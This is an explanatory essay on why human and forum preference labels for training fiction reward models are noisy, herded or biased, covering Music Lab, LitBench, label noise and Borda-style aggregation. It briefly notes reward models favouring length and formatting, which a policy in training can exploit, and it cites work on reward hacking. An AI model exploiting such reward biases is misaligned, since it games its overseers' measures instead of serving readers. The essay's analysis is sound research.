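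People's explanations for their judgments can also be unreliable. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. On some trials they used sleight of hand to give participants the rejected photograph, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only about 13% of the swaps at the time. In the other cases they explained a choice they had not made, sometimes mentioning features that only the rejected face had. The researchers called this choice blindness.

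A person can have a stable preference and a poor memory of what she picked, so the original choices were not necessarily arbitrary. But in a 2014 study, the same research group found that people who accepted a swapped face were later more likely to choose that face when they saw the pair again. Asking someone to defend a choice, even one they never made, can therefore change their next verdict.

### Who readers think wrote the story

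A reader's verdict also depends on who they think wrote the story. In *Bot or not* (2026), Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg had 1,682 adults each read one of six short stories, three written by people and three by ChatGPT on similar themes. They told each reader that the author was a human or an AI, sometimes falsely. Readers rated the AI stories higher on average, but they also rated stories higher when they believed a person had written them. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026) reports that the AI stories' advantage was 6% for quality and 8% for engagement, and that the benefit of a human label was 3%. If the two effects add, truthful labels would cut the AI stories' lead in quality by about half.

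Each person rated only one story, so the experiment compares groups of readers rather than one person's repeated ratings. Comparable groups rated the same text differently when they were told different things about its author. The effect also varied from reader to reader. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*, people with a favorable view of AI gave higher ratings to stories labeled as AI work than skeptics did. Few readers could have identified the author without being told. When another 905 people read one AI story and one human story and guessed which was which, they were right about 40% of the time in one experiment and 52% in the other.

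The penalty for an AI label dates back to at least 2024, when University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* described it. At the time, readers still judged ChatGPT's stories slightly weaker than those by people. The penalty is also hard to remove. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* reports 16 experiments with 27,491 participants. In University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*, co-author Justin Berg says that none of the changes his team tried, such as changing the story's perspective or presenting it as a collaboration, reliably reduced the bias.

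What people say about a labeled story may not match what they do. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 people a short story labeled as written by a human or by AI. They asked each person to assess the story and to say how much money and effort they would spend to finish reading it. People said they preferred human work, but Johnson (2025), in *People say they prefer stories written by humans over AI-generated works*, reports that most were willing to spend the same time and money whatever the label. The answer depended on how the researchers asked, as it did with Slovic's bets.

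Readers may still be right to care about the author. Il Foglio calls the preference for human work an aesthetic prejudice, but Falltide's *The Authorlessness of AI Art* argues that it makes sense for a work's worth to depend on who made it, starting from Leo Tolstoy's definition of art as a human activity. *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025) makes a related point from literary studies, that a text's meaning depends as much on who readers think wrote it, and why, as on the words. For example, a reader who learns that a prison memoir's author was never in prison has good reason to think less of the book, though every sentence is unchanged.

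On this view, two verdicts on the same text under different labels can both be sound, because the reader is judging two different works. The argument is convincing when the labels are true, but less so when readers were misled, since they gave credit for human effort that never took place.

If a judge knows that an AI wrote both stories in a pair and marks both down equally, the penalty cancels out of the preference label, just as a judge's overall generosity does. The penalty can affect the labels when a collection mixes human and AI writing, or when its size depends on the story. A first-person account of a parent's death probably loses more from AI authorship than a puzzle mystery does. Developers then have to decide whether they want the verdict of someone who doesn't know who wrote the story, or of someone who knows it was an AI, as most users of a chat assistant do. They can't leave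 that decision to the reward model, because its only inputs are the prompt and the text.

### Does a label record a preference at all?

Ghafouri and colleagues bring several of these problems together. They argue that developers have spent years on better ways to combine people's answers without first asking whether the answers are preferences. They sort answers into four types, each with its own warning signs and its own treatment:

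| Type of response | What lies behind it | How to detect it | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No real preference, only a task that demands an answer | The answer changes when the same item comes up later | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A preference built from whatever stands out at the time | The answer changes with the wording | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
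| Measurement artifact | Confusion, careless reading or a faulty question | The answer depends on presentation order or suggests a misunderstanding | Fix the task or screen the judges |
| Genuine preference | A real taste or value, perhaps not fully formed | The answer holds across time, wording and related items | Train on it, and allow for differences between people |

Consistency checks can't show whether judges interpret a question the same way, a limitation Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge. One judge may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both could answer consistently, and their disagreement would be mistaken for a difference in taste. The same could happen with fiction if some judges took "better" to mean better written and others took it to mean more enjoyable.

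Ghafouri and colleagues applied the scheme to two existing datasets with 100-point ratings. In one of them, PRISM, people rated AI responses. When the same person rated two nearly identical exchanges, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 cases, or 20%. In 44 of those cases, the exchanges were exactly the same. Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. A reader could see that answer as either balanced or evasive.

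The 57% is a share of the 44 cases in which the person had already been inconsistent, so it can't be taken as the share of all labels that are non-attitudes. The classification also depends on the researchers' own view of whether an exchange gives anyone something to have a preference about. PRISM's participants often rated several models' replies side by side, so a greeting's score may have depended partly on the other replies shown with it.

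The other dataset, PluriHarms, contains 100 people's ratings of how harmful various prompts are. When the same person rated two prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues considered equivalent, the ratings were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a request for a plan to maximize the reactor's power while suppressing automatic shutdown. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a reaction to surface wording, but the person may also not have realized that the second request's technical phrasing described something dangerous.

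The more consistent half of the judges rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average, so inconsistency did not simply cancel out across people. Filtering out the highly inconsistent judges reversed the majority's decision about whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. A developer could not have identified these judges in advance from their demographic and psychological traits, which explained almost none of their inconsistency.

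A changed verdict is not necessarily better, though. Someone who rates nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the scale may explain part of the link between consistency and severity. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether filtering or reweighting judges would improve a reward model.

They argue that inattention cannot be the whole explanation, because people who passed attention checks were inconsistent too. They also argue that a better statistical model of noise would not solve the problem, because it would still treat an empty answer and a context-dependent one as the same kind of error. But they accept that some variation is useful. A judge who picks one response in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and training on it can be reasonable.

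These data all concern values and harm, not art. Ghafouri and colleagues expect stable preferences where one response is clearly better than the other, and the studies of paintings and video clips found a good deal of repeatable taste. Still, the results on harm suggest a risk in cleaning up fiction labels by keeping only the consistent judges. If consistent readers like different kinds of stories than inconsistent readers do, the filtering will change whose taste the labels record as well as how noisy they are.

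## Does a work's success depend on who judged it first?

In most of the studies so far, judges gave their verdicts without knowing anyone else's. Readers and listeners rarely choose that way, because they can see what other people liked from bestseller lists, star ratings and vote counts. The effect of that information is hard to measure because no one can observe how a hit song would have sold if its early listeners had chosen differently. Its sales figures don't show whether it is popular because people like it or because a few early listeners happened to pick it.

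### Eight histories of the same 48 songs

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) avoided this problem by running the same music market several times. Its website, Music Lab, let people listen to 48 songs, rate them and download any of them for free. The researchers picked the bands at random from a music-hosting site and excluded any that toured widely. Neither a student radio DJ nor a pop music editor recognized any of the names. Between October 2004 and March 2005, 14,341 people took part, mostly recruited through a website for teenagers and young adults.

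In the independent condition, a random fifth of the participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The website randomly assigned everyone else to one of eight "worlds", where they could also see how many times each song had been downloaded, counting only downloads by earlier participants in their own world. All the counts started at zero. Because the worlds had the same songs and the same kind of audience, only chance and people's influence on one another could make them turn out differently.

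The researchers ran the experiment twice, with about 7,000 people each time. In experiment 1 the songs appeared in a grid, in a different random order for each person. In experiment 2 they appeared in a single column, and people in the eight worlds saw the most downloaded song at the top.

Salganik and colleagues measured a song's success by its market share $m_i$, which is its share of all the downloads in its world. For inequality within a world they used the Gini coefficient, where $S$ is the number of songs:

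$$G = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{S}\sum_{j=1}^{S} |m_i - m_j|}{2S\sum_{k=1}^{S} m_k}$$

It is 0 if every song has the same share and close to 1 if a single song takes everything. For unpredictability they compared the same song across worlds. With $m_{i,j}$ for song $i$'s share in world $j$ and $W$ for the number of worlds,

$$u_i = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{W}\sum_{k=j+1}^{W} |m_{i,j} - m_{i,k}|}{\binom{W}{2}}$$

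This is the average gap over all 28 pairs of worlds. If a song gets 2% of downloads in one world and 5% in another, the gap for that pair is three percentage points.

Some gaps would appear even if nobody influenced anyone. More than half the participants downloaded nothing, so each world in experiment 1 had only about 830 downloads spread over 48 songs. To measure the effect of chance alone, the researchers randomly split the independent listeners into two halves, each about the size of a world, and calculated the same statistics. They repeated this 1,000 times.

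In both experiments, downloads were spread more unequally across songs in all eight worlds than among the independent listeners, and a song's share of downloads varied more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. Both effects were larger in experiment 2. Songs that did best among independent listeners rarely did badly in any world, and the worst rarely did very well, but almost any other result was possible. For example, Watts wrote in *The New York Times Magazine* in 2007 that "Lockdown", by 52metro, ranked 26th among independent listeners but first in one world and 40th in another.

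Salganik and colleagues treat a song's share of downloads among independent listeners as its quality. That share measures the average taste of one young audience and hides the differences between listeners. It is still a good baseline here because it shows how far a public ranking can drift from the choices people make alone.

The comparison between the two experiments is harder to interpret. Experiment 2 made the counts more prominent, but it also put popular songs where people would see them first. Its audience was 74% women and girls, compared with 36% in experiment 1, though Salganik and colleagues doubt that this difference mattered much. They expect influence to be far stronger in real markets, which also have advertising and critics.

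They also point out that people will seem to agree more about music when they know more about each other's choices. Anyone who saw only one of the eight worlds would find clear favorites and could easily take them as evidence of shared taste.

### What happens when the counts are false

In 2008 Salganik and Watts published a follow-up with 12,207 participants. They first let the songs build up real download counts. Then, in some worlds, they secretly reversed the ranking, so that the most popular song showed the count of the least popular, the second most popular showed that of the second least popular, and so on. New downloads then added to the false counts.

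For most songs, appearing popular led to more downloads, even though the popularity was false. But the very best songs regained much of the popularity they had lost when the ranking was turned upside down. The link between a song's appeal and its popularity was still weaker than in the world where the researchers had left the ranking alone, and people downloaded fewer songs overall.

The recovery makes sense if the counts mainly affected what people tried. In 2012 Coco Krumme and colleagues reanalyzed the original Music Lab data and separated the decision to listen to a song from the decision to download it. Other people's choices affected which songs participants listened to, but made little difference to whether they downloaded a song once they had heard it. A good song near the bottom of the list would then have few listeners, but a high proportion of them would download it.

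Later evidence suggests that this does not always hold. If it did, a developer could easily correct for herding by dividing a story's votes by its number of readers. The result would be close to those readers' private verdicts.

### One extra vote

In *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor tested whether a visible rating also changes what people think of something they have already read. They worked with a news site whose users vote each other's comments up or down. They randomly gave some new comments one up-vote and others one down-vote, and left the rest alone. According to MIT News, the experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months.

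The next person to see a comment with the extra up-vote was 32% more likely to vote it up. The advantage accumulated, and these comments ended with ratings 25% higher on average. A false down-vote had no such lasting effect. It drew more down-votes, but also up-votes from people who seemed to think the comment had been treated unfairly, and the two canceled out.

The site showed comments by date, so an extra vote could not move a comment up the page. The effect could still have come from a change in who voted, which the researchers could check because they could follow the same users over time. *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (Taylor, 2013) reports little sign that the false votes attracted a different kind of voter, but groups of users did vote up a larger share of what they rated. Taylor concludes that at least part of the effect was a change of opinion. Dividing votes by the number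 of readers would not remove that part.

The effect also depended on the topic. It appeared for politics, business, and culture and society, but not for economics, IT, general news or a category called "fun". The result for "fun" doesn't fit the idea that people follow the crowd more on matters of taste, though nobody in this experiment voted on fiction.

Performance order can also sway expert juries. At the Queen Elisabeth competition in Brussels, finalists perform over six nights, two per night, in an order drawn by lot. *Expert Judgment vs. Public Opinion* describes a 2001 analysis by Glejser and Heyndels, who found that finalists ranked higher if they played later in the week, or second on a given night. Ginsburgh and Van Ours (2003), in *Expert opinion and compensation*, used this effect to study eleven of the competition's piano contests. Because the draw affects a pianist's rank but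 is unrelated to ability, they could separate the benefit of a high rank from the benefit of playing well. They concluded that the rank itself helped pianists' later careers.

### Why collecting more votes does not help

Averaging works when judges are independent, but a simple model shows how badly it can fail when voters copy one another.

Suppose two equally good ghost stories, A and B, start with one vote each. Each new voter copies a randomly chosen earlier vote, so the chance of a vote for A equals A's current share of the votes. Mathematicians call this a Pólya urn, because it works like drawing a ball from an urn and putting it back with another of the same color.

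The chance that the next three votes go A, A, B is

$$\frac{1}{2}\times\frac{2}{3}\times\frac{1}{4} = \frac{1}{12}$$

The order A, B, A has the same probability, $\frac{1}{2}\times\frac{1}{3}\times\frac{2}{4}$, and so does B, A, A. Only the totals matter. In general, any particular order in which A receives $k$ of $n$ new votes has probability $k!\,(n-k)!/(n+1)!$, and there are $n!/\big(k!\,(n-k)!\big)$ such orders. Multiplying the two gives

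$$P(\text{A receives } k \text{ of } n \text{ votes}) = \frac{1}{n+1}$$

A's vote total is equally likely to be any number from 0 to $n$. As votes accumulate, A's share settles at a fixed value, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. In half of all histories, that value is below a quarter or above three quarters, so one of two equally good stories finishes with at least three times as many votes as the other.

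More votes make the error harder to see. If 1,000 people voted independently on two equally good stories, story A's share would fall between 47% and 53% about 95% of the time. When votes are copied, the share falls outside that range in about 94% of histories, and an analyst who assumed the votes were independent would wrongly conclude that one story was better. With 100,000 votes, the analyst would be wrong more than 99% of the time.

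In this model, the story that gets the first new vote finishes ahead in three quarters of all histories, while the thousandth voter has almost no effect on the outcome.

Only separate runs with new voters can reveal the tie, and each run gives little information. The variance of A's final share is 1/12, the same as the variance of the average of three independent votes. A run of a million copied votes therefore gives no better estimate of the true split than asking three people who have not seen the totals.

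Real voters do not copy blindly. If they did, the Music Lab results would have been far more chaotic. Suppose instead that 10% of voters judge for themselves and the rest copy. The vote share then drifts toward the true split, but so slowly that an undeserved early lead shrinks on average by only half between the tenth vote and the ten-thousandth. This roughly explains why the best songs in the follow-up could recover and why they took so long.

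### Familiarity

A work's early success can also affect people who never see a vote count. People tend to like things more after encountering them repeatedly, even when they don't remember the encounters. Psychologists call this the mere exposure effect, and Cutting (2003) argues that it helps keep famous paintings famous.

Cutting's example is Gustave Caillebotte, a rich painter who began buying his Impressionist friends' work in 1876, when few others wanted it. He left his collection to the French state, which accepted 38 works and turned down the rest. Cutting took 66 works that Caillebotte had owned or painted and paired each with a similar work by the same artist. He and an assistant spent 20 months counting reproductions of all 132 works in Cornell University's libraries, and found 4,232 in 980 books.

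When 166 Cornell students saw the pairs, they preferred the more often reproduced picture 59% of the time, although they said they recognized only 2.7% of the pictures. Students who had taken art history courses showed the same preference as those who had not. Students overall preferred Caillebotte's choices to the matching works only 47.5% of the time. The works from his collection now in the Musée d'Orsay in Paris averaged about 50 reproductions each, compared with about 10 for the others. Students preferred the works in the museum slightly more often, and the number of reproductions accounted for the difference.

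One objection is that publishers reproduce better paintings more often, so both the books and the students could be responding to quality. Cutting replies that children's preferences did not follow the number of reproductions, though they might have if the popular paintings had some immediate appeal. But children may also miss what adults see in a painting. Cutting also ran an experiment in response. *How do you know if 'bad' art really is bad?* (Meskin, Moore and colleagues, 2013) describes how he briefly showed a class the lesser-known works four times as often as the famous ones. Those students then chose the lesser-known works more often than students who had not seen them in class.

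Meskin and colleagues tested the same idea by showing students landscapes by Thomas Kinkade, an American painter of glowing cottages whom critics despise, and by the respected Victorian painter John Everett Millais. With more exposure, the students liked the Kinkades less, but this did not happen with the Millais paintings. Meskin and colleagues infer that repeated viewing lets people notice how good or bad a painting is. They suggest, as a rough test, that a picture you like less the more you see it is probably bad.

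However, they come close to making that test circular. While preparing further experiments, they considered using paintings by Armen Eloyan as examples of bad art, but dropped him because the paintings grew on them. Excluding paintings for this reason makes it hard to find that bad art becomes more likable.

Cutting objects in his reply, *Mere Exposure and Aesthetic Realism* (2014), that a single painter cannot represent all bad art. But he accepts that exposure may work differently on good and bad paintings, and says he never denied that quality matters. He sees exposure as one influence among several, along with early purchases, museums and publicity. On that view, familiarity can preserve one work's early advantage over another of similar merit, but it won't necessarily make a poor one succeed. In principle, repeated exposure could also make readers fonder of AI prose.

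### Upvotes as training data

Training a reward model takes tens of thousands of preference labels, and websites already hold millions of votes. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) turned Reddit votes into a training set for judging fiction. They used WritingPrompts, a forum where one user posts an idea for a story and others reply with stories. Readers vote on the replies, which number more than a million.

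Fein and colleagues paired stories written for the same prompt and recorded the one with more upvotes as the winner. Nobody had necessarily read both, so these labels are not choices between two stories in the way that a paid judge's are. To make them more reliable, the researchers removed very short and very long stories and applied four further filters:

| Filter | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
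| Minimum votes | Each story needs at least 10 upvotes | Small counts are noisy |
| Vote gap | The loser must trail by at least 25% of the winner's total | Close results say little |
| Timing | The winner must have been posted later | Earlier stories have longer to collect votes |
| Length | Winners must be longer and shorter than losers equally often | Before this step, 65% of winners were the longer story |

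This left 43,827 pairs for training, mostly from 2014 to 2022, and 2,480 newer pairs for testing. The best reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss picked the story with more upvotes in 78% of the test pairs. The strongest AI judge without special training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did so in 73%. Asking the trained models to write out their reasoning first did not improve their accuracy.

The filters clearly improved accuracy. A small reward model trained without the timing rule stopped improving at 65%, and one trained without the length rule reached 70% and usually rated the longer story higher, even though both had far more training pairs. But the test pairs had passed the same filters as the filtered training pairs, so some of the improvement may come from a closer match between training and test data. The improvement therefore does not prove that the filtered labels are closer to what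 readers would prefer.

An accuracy of 78% means that luck alone decided at most 44% of the pairs. If luck alone had decided a fraction $a$ of them, a model that reads only the text could be right at most $1 - a/2$ of the time. Something in the writing therefore predicts the winner in most pairs, though it could be quality or anything else that reliably attracts votes on this forum.

Fein and colleagues tested whether other readers shared the reward model's preferences. They had two versions of GPT-4 write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the reward model picked the best and worst story for each prompt. Then 46 people in the United States and Britain compared the two stories without seeing any votes. They chose the one the reward model had picked as best 57% of the time and the one it had picked as worst 41% of the time.

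This is the most valuable test in the study because the readers were independent of Reddit's vote counts, but the result is weak. The highest and lowest of 64 scores should be very far apart, so readers who shared the model's taste should have found these choices easy. Part of the shortfall is probably due to differences in personal taste, which no single score can predict, and part may be due to the GPT-4 stories being rather alike. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance on the same stories.

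### The herding that the filters leave

The vote-gap rule works well against ordinary sampling error when there are many votes. If 1,000 people voted independently on two equally good stories, a gap of 25% would almost never occur. In the urn model, copying makes such gaps common. A pair of equally good stories fails the rule only if A's share of the votes ends between 3/7 and 4/7, which happens in one history out of seven. The other 86% would pass as clear wins.

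The timing rule is more effective. Suppose the earlier story has $k$ votes when the later one arrives with a single vote. If voters only copy earlier votes, the later story finishes far enough ahead to enter the dataset with probability $(3/7)^k$. When the earlier story has five votes, this probability is about 1%. A later story that overcomes a lead that large therefore probably did so on merit. When two stories arrive almost together, $k$ is close to 1 and the probability is 43%, so the rule does little to prevent a lucky early vote from deciding the label.

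The minimum of 10 votes can also hide the effect of an unlucky early down-vote. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Glenski and Weninger, 2016) repeated the random-vote experiment on Reddit itself, with 93,019 posts and 96,486 comments. An extra up-vote raised the final scores of posts by 11% on average. For comments, the average rise was not statistically significant, but a single down-vote cut the average final score by 37%.

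That is the reverse of the pattern Muchnik and colleagues found, and differences in the two websites' design may explain why. Reddit orders comments by votes and by default shows only the top 200 under a post. In a busy discussion, one early down-vote may push a new comment out of sight before other users can offset the vote. Glenski and Weninger did not record where the comments in their study appeared on the page, so they could not confirm this explanation.

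Stories on WritingPrompts are comments, so this finding is more relevant to them than the result for posts. If a good story loses readers after an early down-vote, it may never reach 10 votes and so be left out of the dataset. If it reaches 10, it may be labeled the worse story in a comparison. But few prompts attract hundreds of stories, so the effect on WritingPrompts could be smaller than in the large discussions that Glenski and Weninger sampled.

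None of the filters controls for the author's reputation. Regular contributors can build a following, and fans who recognize a name may vote early and generously. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that upvotes partly reflect social motives and that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged.

Much of this distortion may harm a reward model less than it harms individual writers, because the model learns from thousands of prompts, each with, in effect, its own separate history. If luck makes one good ghost story fail and another succeed, the errors have no consistent connection with the writing and largely average out.

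Errors do not average out when early voters share a taste. People who read new stories first may be in a hurry, for instance, and favor quick jokes over stories that build slowly. Their votes would give the jokes an early lead on many prompts, and later readers would extend it. The reward model would then learn to score jokes higher, because the pattern would be consistent across its training data. When Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs themselves, they noticed that winners often had a surprising twist or a clever punchline. The vote totals don't show whether this reflects the taste of most of the forum's readers or that of its earliest voters.

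A developer could test whether early votes affected a story's success by showing the same stories to new readers in random order with the votes hidden. Glenski and Weninger cite work by Lerman and Hogg, who found that random order gave the least biased ratings but showed people more that did not interest them. This test would not remove the effects of the forum's history, because its writers have had years to learn which stories win there, and readers who dislike those stories may have left.

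## What does a reward model learn when its judges disagree?

A reward model has to turn conflicting judgments, whether from paid judges or forum voters, into one score per story. When two judges read the same pair of ghost stories and choose differently, one may have made a mistake, for instance by skimming, or they may have different tastes. It may also be that most judges favor something other than good writing, such as length, while a few do not. The Bradley-Terry model represents all of this disagreement only through the gap between the two stories' scores. Each of these causes affects the gap differently, and collecting more labels corrects only for the mistakes.

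### Slips shrink the gaps

Suppose 90% of careful judges would choose story A over story B, but one label in five, at random, records the wrong story. The share of labels that favor A is then

$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$$

The score gap that matches a win rate of $p$ is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, so the gap falls from 2.20 to 1.05. In general, if a fraction $\varepsilon$ of labels are wrong, a true win rate of $p$ becomes

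$$p' = \varepsilon + (1 - 2\varepsilon)\,p$$

As long as $\varepsilon$ is below one half, $p'$ rises with $p$ and passes 50% at the same point, so the story that careful judges prefer still gets the higher score. But the score gaps shrink, and large gaps shrink the most. When a fifth of the labels are wrong, a gap of 1 becomes 0.57 and a gap of 2 becomes 0.99. Even a story that every careful judge would choose scores only 1.39 higher, because a fifth of its labels still favor the other story.

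Judges probably make more mistakes on close calls, as the repeated comparisons in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* suggest. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) models this by dividing every gap by a temperature. Doubling the temperature halves every gap, so judges who would have labeled a pair correctly 90% of the time do so only 75% of the time. A developer can easily undo this uniform shrinkage by halving $\beta$ as well, because the ideal policy depends only on $r/\beta$.

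Slips mainly increase the number of labels a developer needs. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of labels are wrong, it takes about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many to be equally sure which of two closely matched stories is ahead, or 2.8 times as many when a fifth are wrong. Experiments with artificial noise are consistent with this. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 simulated labels, and the results still followed the same scaling trend, slightly less tightly. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced real labels with random ones. The reward model scored 76% and 63% on two standard tests, where guessing gives 50%, when half the labels were replaced, but learned essentially nothing when all of them were.

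Judges' slips can also favor one side, for example if tired judges tend to click the left-hand story. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) shows that swapping the two outputs along with the label makes such errors favor neither side. Its guarantee requires error rates below 50% and a loss whose penalties for a score gap and for the opposite gap always add up to the same total. The usual Bradley-Terry loss lacks this property.

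All of this assumes that judges' mistakes are unrelated to the writing they judge. If judges skim long stories and miss their flaws, their mistakes will consistently favor long stories, and more labels will not average them out.

### A shared leaning looks like quality

Let $q$ be a story's merit in the eyes of the judges, $\ell$ its length in hundreds of words, and $b$ the strength of the judges' leaning toward length. Then

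$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(q_A - q_B + b(\ell_A - \ell_B)\big)$$

A reward model that gives every story the score $r = q + b\ell$ fits these labels perfectly. With $b = 0.2$, an extra 500 words adds a full point, so the longer of two equally good stories wins 73% of the time. Collecting more labels only makes the estimate of $b$ more precise. Asking the same judges again would not reveal their preference for length, because they would show it both times. A preference that all the judges share also makes them agree more.

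The labels also can't show that the leaning toward longer stories is a mistake. Judges' choices depend only on the sum $q + b\ell$, and a longer story may be better developed. Longer stories won most of the Reddit pairs before Fein and colleagues balanced them, but the votes don't show how much of that advantage reflected quality.

Reward models pick up such leanings. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), their scores have tracked length regardless of content since the method was first used on language models, and judges also reward responses that match the user's beliefs. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) reports similar biases involving bold text, paragraph breaks and exclamation marks, as in "Sure!". *One Bias After Another* (2026) still found correlations of 0.27 to 0.37 between length and score in reward models trained to remove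 this bias. In one case, a further correction raised the correlation from 0.37 to 0.44.

Removing a reward model's bias toward longer responses can also remove something people want. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a 2025 study by Bu and colleagues in which balancing the lengths of chosen and rejected responses weakened the link between reward and length but lowered overall accuracy. On prompts where judges favored the longer answer, the failure rate more than doubled. Even a small bias still deserves attention, because a policy in training can add words more easily than it can improve a plot.

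### Private taste becomes an average

Suppose 70% of readers prefer a funny ghost story to a frightening one by two points, and the other 30% prefer the frightening one by two points. A random reader picks the funny story with probability $0.7 \times 0.88 + 0.3 \times 0.12 = 0.65$, so the reward model learns a gap of 0.63, which matches no reader's preference. The labels would look the same if every reader were nearly indifferent and chose the funny story 65% of the time. More labels from these readers would only make the 65% estimate more precise.

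Telling the two cases apart requires knowing who gave each label, but few datasets keep that information. *Whose Gold?* (2026) could not use two well-known datasets to compare different groups of judges. PRISM assigns each conversation to a single participant, so no two people rate the same item. The original release of HelpSteer2 contains only combined scores.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what the Bradley-Terry loss does with such labels. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a judge but is missing from the reward model's input, such as her identity, her mood or the instructions she followed. They proved that the loss combines verdicts across hidden contexts in the same way as a voting rule called Borda count. In an election, Borda count gives a candidate one point each time a voter ranks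 a rival below it. For a set $\mathcal{A}$ of outputs to the same prompt, it amounts to an average win rate:

$$B(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} P(a \succ b)$$

According to the theorem, the fitted scores satisfy $r(a) > r(b)$ exactly when $B(a) > B(b)$. The theorem assumes that the developer picks pairs uniformly at random, has unlimited labels, uses a reward model that can give any output any score, and adds a small penalty on large scores to keep them finite. It also assumes that the order in which judges see the two outputs makes no difference.

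An equation in Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, shows why the theorem holds. At the scores that minimize the loss, every output satisfies

$$B(a) = \lambda\, r(a) + \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big)$$

The sum is the win rate that the scores predict, and $\lambda$ is a small constant from the penalty. The right-hand side rises with $r(a)$ and is otherwise the same for every output, so a higher win rate requires a higher score. An and Du (2026) point out in their review, *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, that developers end up with this voting rule even when they did not mean to choose one.

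Borda count tends to favor compromises. For example, half the readers might rank one of ten ghost stories first and the other half rank it last, while everyone ranks another story third. The divisive story wins 50% of its comparisons and the third-place story wins 78%, so the reward model scores the third-place story clearly higher, even though readers would split evenly in a direct vote between the two.

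Siththaranjan and colleagues also identify a case where averaging doesn't cause this harm. If readers' private reactions are independent and equally spread for every story, ranking by win rate gives the same order as ranking by average liking. This guarantee doesn't hold when some stories divide readers more than others, and ambitious fiction probably divides them more than other fiction.

Comparisons also leave out how much each reader cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would slightly prefer not to see information about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. The information matters a great deal to the minority, but each of them gets only one vote per comparison. No method can always recover the average benefit from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited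 data, and Procaccia and colleagues prove a similar result for only two judges and two outputs. Researchers disagree about how large the loss is in practice. Earlier work found that it could grow exponentially in bad cases, while *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, analyzes a version of the training with capped rewards and calls it "decent".

A reward model also learns a blend when its labels answer two different questions. In one Anthropic dataset, half the labels record which response was more helpful and half record which was less harmful, but the reward model's input doesn't include which question the judge answered. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on pairs of safe and harmful responses to prompts that people had written to trick a chatbot. A model trained on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful response higher 52% of the time,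 and one trained on the harmlessness labels did so 4% of the time. Training on both gave 25%. A reward model trained on fiction labels could blend judges' standards in the same way if they interpret "better" differently.

### Five voters and three colors

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot et al., 2025) gives a small example in which the option with the best average rank is not the majority's first choice. Five people rank three colors. Two rank them red, green, blue, and the other three rank them blue, red, green.

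With two points for a first place and one for a second, red gets $2 \times 2 + 3 \times 1 = 7$ points, blue gets $3 \times 2 = 6$ and green gets 2. Red wins on Borda count and therefore gets the highest score from the reward model, although three of the five people like blue best. Solving for the Bradley-Terry scores shows what goes wrong:

| Comparison | People who prefer the first color | Share predicted by the fitted scores |
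|---|---|---|
| Red or blue | 40% | 58% |
| Red or green | 100% | 82% |
| Blue or green | 60% | 78% |

The model gets each color's average win rate right. Red's predicted win rates of 58% and 82% average 70%, its true rate. But the model is wrong about every individual pair, and it predicts that red usually beats blue when blue actually wins more often.

If green were not an option, blue would win by three votes to two. Adding green makes red the winner because everyone prefers red to green, which gives red five more wins, while blue gains only three. Everyone ranks green directly below red, as they might rank a slightly clumsier draft of the same story. A developer could therefore push a story to the top by adding clumsier drafts of it to the comparisons.

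The blue voters could also win by lying. If they put red last, blue gets 6 points, green 5 and red 4. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, consider this less pressing for language models, which have practically unlimited possible outputs.

Adding a near-duplicate of one response can change which response wins, even when nobody can tell the duplicates apart. Suppose descriptions of Paris that focus on romance beat those about art 60% of the time and those about food 55% of the time, while art beats food 70% of the time. Romance then has the highest average win rate, 57.5%, against 55% for art. If we add a second, nearly identical food description, romance falls to 56.7% and art rises to 60%, even though no one's preferences have changed. Art moves ahead because its 70% win rate against food now counts twice in its average.

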